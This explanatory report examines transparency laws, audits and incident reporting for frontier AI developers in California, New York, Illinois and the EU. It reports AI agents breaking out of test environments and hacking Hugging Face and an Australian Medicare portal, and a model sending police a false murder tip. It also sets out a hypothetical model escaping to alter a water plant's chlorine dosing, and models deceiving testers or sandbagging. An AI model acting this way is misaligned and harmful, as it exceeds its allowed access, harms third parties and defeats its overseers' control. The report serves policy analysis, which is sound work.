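# Transparency rules, independent audits and AI literacy as government tools for frontier AI

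## Frontier AI and the information governments lack

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which write text and software, analyse data and increasingly carry out long tasks without help. Very few companies build them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, while Mistral in France and several Chinese firms are at or near the same level. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law aimed at these companies, and the European Union regulates their models under its AI Act. The American laws mainly require large developers to disclose information. Developers must publish an account of how they manage severe risks, report serious incidents to the authorities and, in Illinois from 2028, give an independent auditor access to their files.

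### Who counts as a frontier developer

A law of this kind has to define which companies it covers, and one way is by the capability of their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. (The paper argues for audits, and several of its many co-authors work at organisations whose business is testing AI models.) The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a very similar twelve-month rule, but applies it only to models and not to the software around them.

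A capability threshold targets what people worry about, and it rises automatically as the field advances. But it is awkward to administer, because somebody has to choose the tests and a developer cannot be sure before training a model which side of the threshold it will fall on. The number of systems covered also depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues expect that very few would qualify if scores stopped climbing. A specialised model, such as one trained mostly on biological data, could be dangerous in its own field but score badly on general tests and so fall below the threshold.

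The three states used computing power and revenue instead. California's law, SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a *large* frontier developer, and most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers. Illinois and New York use the same two thresholds. New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the state's law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

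Such numbers are easier to apply, and a company can usually work out in advance where it stands, but they are only proxies. A company that learned to train more efficiently could build a frontier-level model below the computing threshold, and as computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will cross it. The statutory count also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, although using more of it has become an important way to get better answers. The revenue test misses a start-up that has raised billions from investors but doesn't yet have anything to sell.

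California's legislators conceded part of this in the law itself, finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for ones that outsiders can verify. At present the developer is often the only party that knows how much computing power it used, so the company holds the figure that decides whether it must disclose anything. The European Union has a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models directly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS.

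### What the state laws mean by catastrophic risk

All three state laws aim at "catastrophic risk" and define it almost word for word alike. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

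- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois add that a fall in share value is not property damage.

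The state laws define catastrophic risk much more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in thousands of users over several years, the toll could far exceed 50 without arising from a single incident or involving any of the listed acts. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine addiction and self-harm too, and the European rules cover infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm. A developer's report on catastrophic risk under the state laws need not cover any of these.

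### What a company knows and a regulator does not

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows much more than the other, as the seller of a used car usually does. Suppose an AI company is using a model internally that is stronger than anything it sells. Its staff know how the model behaved in tests, which tests it failed, and that an outsider got into a server last month. A regulator can try the public product and read the company's published description of its testing, but can't tell from that description whether the company left out a bad result.

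An Australian case shows how long such a gap can last. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal holding statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency concerned, Services Australia, twelve weeks later, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that the company had taken too long, as the headline of Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) records. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) point to delays in Canberra as well.

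The American state laws probably would not have forced an earlier report. The incidents they make reportable mostly involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nothing in these accounts suggests that this happened.

Brundage and colleagues expect the gap to widen. Companies may keep their most dangerous systems in-house or give them only to selected customers, so tests of public products would reveal less. Companies already withhold some details, such as how they think an attacker might use a model to make a weapon, because publishing them would help the attacker. Systems in which several models work together are harder to understand from their final output. More capable models may also deceive the people testing them or deliberately do badly on a test.

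The same paper describes an effect on competition that economists call adverse selection. A careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less on safety work. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careless developer gains a competitive advantage.

Some of the information governments lack is not known to anyone, including developers, who do not fully understand the systems they build. A reporting duty cannot make a company disclose what it does not know.

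### Three routes out of the company

*Public disclosure* makes information available to everyone. *Confidential reporting* gives it to a government body that keeps it from the public. *Auditor access* lets an outside examiner see it under a duty of secrecy and then report a conclusion. Anyone can check or criticise a public document, but a company will leave out whatever would help a thief, a rival or a weapon-maker. A confidential report can include more, and its value depends on the officials who read it. An auditor may see nearly everything, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

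The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses all three.

| Tool | What the public gets | What the government gets | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the developer finds, judges and reduces catastrophic risk | The text, less redactions | The same | The full text |
| Transparency report on a new model, often part of a longer "system card" | Basic facts and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments, less redactions | The same | The full text |
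| Critical safety incident report | Anonymised, aggregated information once a year | The report | Whatever the audit requires |
| Summary of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | No right to see it | The summary, normally every three months | Whatever the audit requires |
| Audit report | A summary and a redacted copy | A redacted copy | The auditor writes it |

California and New York have the first four tools but no compulsory audit. In both states and in Illinois, a developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. No outside examiner has a right under the California and New York laws to compare the redacted and original versions. The auditor in Illinois will have that right, though the developer may require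 the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Officials may share incident reports with other authorities, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York do so through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

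There may not be enough people to read them. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute at over 100, and the whole field of outside safety testing for frontier AI at perhaps a few hundred people.

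### Between leaving companies alone and licensing them

A government could leave all this to reputation and the market, or it could license frontier AI, barring companies from releasing a model until an official body finds it safe enough. Most countries treat new medicines in roughly this way. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023. The idea came back briefly in 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, talked of a possible executive order under which such models would be released "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

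Disclosure rules and audits fall between these two. They govern what other people know about a company, but do not themselves set a safety level its models must reach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* most resembles a licence, since it bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office that receives it does not approve the model.

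The laws do bind a developer to its own safety framework, and in New York and Illinois a company that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. But because the company writes the framework, it can comply by setting lax standards and meeting them. It cannot lawfully make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance, and the laws rely on companies finding it embarrassing or expensive to publish a weak plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a campaign group's critique, questions whether California can enforce even these limited requirements, since the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Relying on such sources would be as much a reason to require audits as to require licensing.

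Liability is a separate tool that applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no new right to sue and leave existing remedies unchanged. In a lawsuit, a company might still use an audit report as evidence that it took care, and a victim might use the company's published promises as evidence that it did not.

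These tools do little good if the test results are unreliable or if nobody can interpret them. Measurement science is the study of how to turn observations into quantities with a known meaning and uncertainty. Without it, two developers can each report a "low" risk of weapons misuse based on different tests, and a reader cannot compare the two ratings.

AI literacy means the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and judge AI systems and claims about them. An official needs it to notice when the main question is missing from an incident report, and a journalist or voter needs some of it to understand a system card.

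### Which duties apply, and when

As of December 2026, only California's law, of the three state laws, has its main duties in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and covers frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The European AI Act also binds developers of general-purpose models.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register by that day, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's rules on disclosure statements and whistleblower protection take effect the same day. Its framework and audit duties do not apply until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois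 act gives no separate date for transparency reports, which is odd because a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require until 2028.

The rest is voluntary, including the June executive order's access scheme, the White House accord of September 2026, and the agreements under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Signing the European code of practice is also optional, but developers that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act.

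## What disclosure laws require of AI developers

The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their wording. CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A few of the seemingly minor differences between the three laws determine how soon an official learns of an accident and whether an employee can safely report one.

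### Safety frameworks

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. In AGORA's copy of the California law, the framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects. Some concern the decision to release a model: the thresholds at which its capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, and the review before release or extensive internal use. Others concern the company's internal operations. The company must describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, how it recognises and responds to incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The remaining subjects are outside assessment, industry standards, internal governance and updates to the framework.

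The law specifies which subjects a developer must address but lets the developer decide its approach to each. For example, a developer must explain its approach to using third parties, but it doesn't have to hire any, and a framework that admitted to using them rarely would arguably comply. New York requires slightly more. Under the New York State Senate's text, a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois refer only to "approaches". A court might one day read New York's wording as requiring a company to describe its actual practice rather than its general intentions.

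Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for it. The developer may therefore operate under a new rule for a month before anyone outside the company can read it.

### Transparency reports

A company must publish the second document when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer, large or not, must give some basic facts, none of them about danger: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

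Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also describe how much outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their framework for the model. Only Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The Illinois General Assembly intended this to make a company's claims easier to verify.

Two definitions limit which models need a report. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no report, however capable it is. A model given to outsiders mainly so they can evaluate it or help develop it doesn't need one either. Developers also largely decide for themselves what counts as a "substantially modified" model, because their own frameworks must set out how they make that judgement. A developer that improves a model in many small steps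 could argue that no single step required a new report.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the oversight office must agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois text also refers to the agency's agreement.

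Companies may redact the documents they publish, but that right does not obviously extend to these internal-use summaries. Since the company writes the summary, however, it can leave out most of what it would have redacted. Only officials with a need to know (in New York, with authorisation) may read it. New York may share the summaries with other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries, so SB 53 gives California officials no express power to send one to the federal government, even if it contains something alarming.

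### Protection for whistleblowers

None of the three laws provides for on-site inspections. Reports from employees are therefore one of the few ways a state can learn that a developer is ignoring its framework, at least until the Illinois audits begin.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Journalists are not among the permitted recipients. Covered employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Other staff, such as an engineer on an unrelated product who finds the same evidence, must rely on California's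 general whistleblower statute.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The person who files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing see the reports every quarter. If a punished employee goes to court, they must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

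Illinois copied the internal reporting channel and the ban on retaliation, but not the provisions on proof and fees. It did extend its general Whistleblower Act to any employee, not just safety staff, who discloses a violation of the new law in good faith. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act covers more companies and requires more of them. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (California also has a training-data law, AB 2013.) The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic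 risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The voluntary code of practice specifies the documents companies produce to meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office a framework, and then a Model Report for each model by the time the model goes on the European market. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and describe the tests, safeguards and any outside evaluation behind it. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European regulator therefore receives a full justification for each model that the public may never see, while an American state receives the same summaries as the public.

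These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower protection has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

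### Reporting an incident

California, New York and Illinois use one definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

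The European definition is wider. It includes serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
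| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | Concluding that one occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
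| First annual summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | None |

A hypothetical case shows how the American deadlines interact. Suppose Larkfield, a large developer based in San Francisco, offers its models in all three states. On Sunday, February 28, 2027, a model that its staff use to write and test software escapes from a test environment, enters the control system of a water-treatment plant and changes the chlorine dosing. A plant worker breathes in chlorine gas and goes to the hospital. At nine on Monday morning, Larkfield's engineers find the logs and see that the model can still reach the controls. Larkfield must report the incident because it is a loss of control that has caused bodily injury.

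Because people at the plant are still in danger, Larkfield has until nine on Tuesday to notify a suitable authority, such as the local police or fire service. The laws let the company choose the authority and do not list what it must disclose. The police would presumably learn which plant is involved and that somebody needs to disconnect it.

By nine on Thursday, Larkfield must report to New York's oversight office and to the two Illinois authorities. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. New York's form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Larkfield does not have to tell anyone how the model had scored in earlier tests, whether it entered other systems, or whether staff had warned of problems before. It may amend its report as it learns more, but does not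 have to.

California's deadline is Tuesday, March 16, so officials in Larkfield's home state could be the last to hear, and they would get the same few facts. But a company would probably send all the reports together, making the shortest deadline the effective one nationwide.

When the reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose the engineers found only suspicious traffic on Monday, and Larkfield's lawyers then took two weeks to establish that the model had caused the injury. In New York and Illinois, the period would have started as soon as the facts supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Larkfield could argue that California's period started only when the lawyers finished, because that was when it "discovered" the incident.

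The public might learn nothing from these filings. The incident would appear as part of an anonymous total in the annual summaries due from California and New York in January 2028 and from Illinois a year later.

If the plant had been in Rotterdam and Larkfield had signed the European code, Larkfield would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if the plant had suffered serious and irreversible disruption.

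### When nobody is hurt

If the plant worker had escaped injury, Larkfield would probably have had nothing to report in any of the three states. Something similar happened in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of AI agents working for roughly two and a half days. By its account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it days later. The agents reached five customer datasets, but no one was killed or injured, and the event did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily.

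California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, voluntary disclosure covered at most about a third of the incidents, and the state learned the larger number by investigating. Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The suit invokes California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither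 of which requires anyone to have been hurt.

A reporting deadline also does little if the company never notices the event. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an event or believes one has occurred, and the state laws do not expressly require developers to monitor their models during training. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thinks such rules may be necessary but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

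### Penalties and the Illinois start date

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties in each state. California caps them at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set a higher limit for repeat offences, but California does not. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, with just over $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large ones. A well-funded start-up without much revenue could breach the duty and owe no penalty under these laws.

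Illinois's frontier AI act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The statute delays only the framework and the audit. On a plain reading, the requirements for transparency reports, internal-use summaries and 72-hour incident reports, and the ban on misleading statements, all begin when the act takes effect. Law firms' descriptions of this timetable could mislead a client. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says "many substantive compliance obligations" begin in 2028, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* refers to "certain obligations", including the audit.

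Federal rules could still replace part of these state requirements. Each state can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also required independent audits.

### Holding OpenAI to its own framework

A framework restrains a company only if someone can show that the company broke it. The first prominent attempt to show this came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk levels and safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had released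 the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the safeguards as meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that it didn't have to apply them because its framework called for them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and presented the report as a clarification. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

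Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove the absence of autonomy. Few safety claims about any AI model would meet that standard of proof, but the benchmark results make OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept on trust.

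If OpenAI misread the framework, the autonomy condition was new. A new condition that removes a safeguard looks like a material change, for which SB 53 requires a revised framework and a published justification. A sentence in a model's safety report does not seem an adequate substitute. The statute excuses a misleading statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework.

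OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so a company has some reason to write vague rules. But the Midas Project could make its case from published documents, as the law was meant to let outsiders do.

The case also shows a drawback of making such promises binding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high threshold but classified it there as a precaution. Companies may become slower to make cautious classifications if doing so brings legal duties.

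California has not publicly resolved the dispute. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The same month, Bonta described an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" to strengthen his office's in-house expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. The Midas Project cannot seek the law's penalties itself.

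## Whether disclosure changes what AI companies do

Much of the reasoning behind SB 53 came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. The report recommended that companies publish their safety practices and report harmful incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check what companies say. It took no position on any particular bill. SB 53 turned most of these recommendations into law but did not require outside checks.

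Laid out step by step, the case for compulsory disclosure has four premises:

1. AI companies hold information that the public needs.
2. Left alone, they disclose too little of it, or disclose it too late.
3. Somebody able to act on the information will read it.
4. Companies then behave better.

A person could agree that AI companies withhold important facts and still oppose a disclosure law, because the disclosures might go unread or might not change what companies do.

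### Tobacco, oil and what companies know

Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with two histories. Tobacco companies had research of their own confirming that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. (The report adds that AI companies need not share these motives.)

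The tobacco and oil histories are imperfect arguments for disclosure, because in both cases the central fact was already public and the companies cast doubt on it. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in medical journals in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed it in 1964. Academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' private ones. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson, writing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that industry claims need independent verification.

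AI companies control information about their products more tightly than tobacco companies did. Doctors could study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but nobody outside an AI company can study a model that only its staff use. According to the report, a government could use the missing information to design rules, choose whom to investigate, and decide which AI products to buy. The first premise seems sound, though companies don't fully understand their own systems.

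### What companies publish voluntarily

The California report relied on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring project led from Stanford, for evidence that companies disclose too little. Rishi Bommasani is a lead author of both, so they are not independent sources. The index awards points for 100 kinds of information, from the sources of training data to a model's effects on the economy. For the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Most of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. The team gathered public information itself for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

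The companies' average transparency score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They usually published the results of safety and capability tests, but seldom with enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and training on the questions makes a model look more capable than it is.

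The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of the steep fall since then comes from the team rewriting the indicators for 2025 and adding companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The 2024 peak was also somewhat artificial, because the index had begun asking companies for reports and many used them to publish facts for the first time.

Still, six of the companies scored in both years lost points, from 2 (Amazon) to 37 (Mistral). Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. No change in scoring can explain why AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

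A company can score low on this index without hiding a danger, because many of the 100 points concern matters such as data workers, copyright and energy, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the subject of the state laws. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, three of which are shown here with the overall result.

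| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

These grades are the reviewers' well-informed opinions. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a grade. On some indicators, companies gain by agreeing with the institute. They get credit for answering its survey, which only five of the nine did, and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One reviewer is the president of Encode, an advocacy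 group that campaigned for SB 53.

The institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are true, and that it struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. This may partly explain Mistral's last place, because under the European rules, developers send most of their safety documents to the AI Office, where the institute's reviewers cannot see them.

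Together, the indices are good evidence that voluntary disclosure is patchy and that a company can quietly reverse it, but they do little to show whether the missing facts would change anyone's judgement of a model.

### Two notices that came late

The Australian Medicare breach, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a public statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data, has the best-documented timeline of any such case because a senator forced the release of almost 100 pages of emails and texts. Information Age used them to reconstruct the delay in reporting it. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, got into the portal in the early hours of June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on September 10. The email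 sat for about 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anybody. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the second delay.

The second case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records,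 marked as spam.

US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report a fake murder tip that its AI model had sent to police, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Two days after notifying the authorities, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar cases. The company judged their real-world impact minimal and had briefed the White House.

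Neither event caused much harm, but in both cases the company chose when to tell the authorities, who had no way of finding out sooner.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic searched its own test records. Nine days later, it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth break-in, from January, which came to light only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

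Anthropic did not know about the January break-in for about seven months, so it could not have reported it during that time. The prospect of an outsider reading the files seems to have done more to reveal the break-in than any reporting duty would have.

A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee speed either. Australian law requires organisations to tell the privacy regulator about serious data breaches. Services Australia, the victim of the Medicare breach, reported 165 of its own between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and in 117 cases it took at least 50 days to report after learning of the incident, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI, which appears to have had no comparable duty, took 29 days. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that American health workers often fail to report vaccine side effects even where reporting is mandatory.

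### Who reads the documents

In the best-known case against disclosure laws, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common regulatory tools in America and among the least successful. It works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them clearly, and recipients read them, understand them and choose better as a result. Most people don't want to study a mortgage or a medical consent form, and each new form leaves them less attention for the others. Legislators still keep passing such laws because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone.

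There is good evidence that shoppers rarely read software licence agreements. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it.

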